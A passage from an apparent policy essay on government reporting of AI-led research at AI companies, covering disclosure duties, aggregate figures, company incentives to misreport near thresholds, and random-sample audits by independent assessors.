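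A legal duty could reduce what governments learn. Some workshop participants with government experience said companies were quite willing to share information informally. Once disclosure is compulsory, a company's lawyers may insist on approving every answer, and the law may keep requiring figures that no longer matter. CSET suggests informal requests and voluntary partnerships where possible, but these work only while companies want to cooperate, and a company with something alarming to hide may not want to.

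Industry totals hide individual companies' figures, but less well when there are few companies. Suppose three developers report that together they used 400 units of compute on internal agents. A developer that used 150 can work out that its two rivals used 250 between them, and if one rival has published its own figure, the developer can work out the other's. A total can also hide the most important change, since one company could automate nearly everything while the other two cut back.

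Gaming is harder to prevent. Chan and colleagues worry that companies will understate automation to avoid government intervention, while CSET's point about investors suggests that companies may also be tempted to overstate it. The temptation to understate grows if a figure triggers legal duties. If new rules applied once AI led 30% of a company's research, a company at 29% would have a strong reason to rate AI's role in the next few tasks a little lower.

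An outside auditor could catch this without publishing any secrets. Suppose a company reports that AI leads 26% of its research tasks, and the auditor picks 200 tasks at random and rates them independently. If the company's figure is right, the auditor's will usually fall within about six percentage points of it:

1.96 × √(0.26 × 0.74 / 200) ≈ 0.06

If the auditor finds 40%, the company has to explain the discrepancy. The check would miss a small distortion around a threshold, and it works only if the auditor chooses the tasks and has access to the full records. The company and the auditor also need to agree on what "leads" means, which is one reason to use a shared task list such as Epoch AI's.

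METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can get this kind of access, but only if the developer agrees, as Anthropic did. Under OpenAI's plan, the developer would still hire its own annual auditor, and an auditor that wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. The plan would have CAISI certify the organizations that carry out technical assessments. Having CAISI also assign them to companies would remove most of that incentive.
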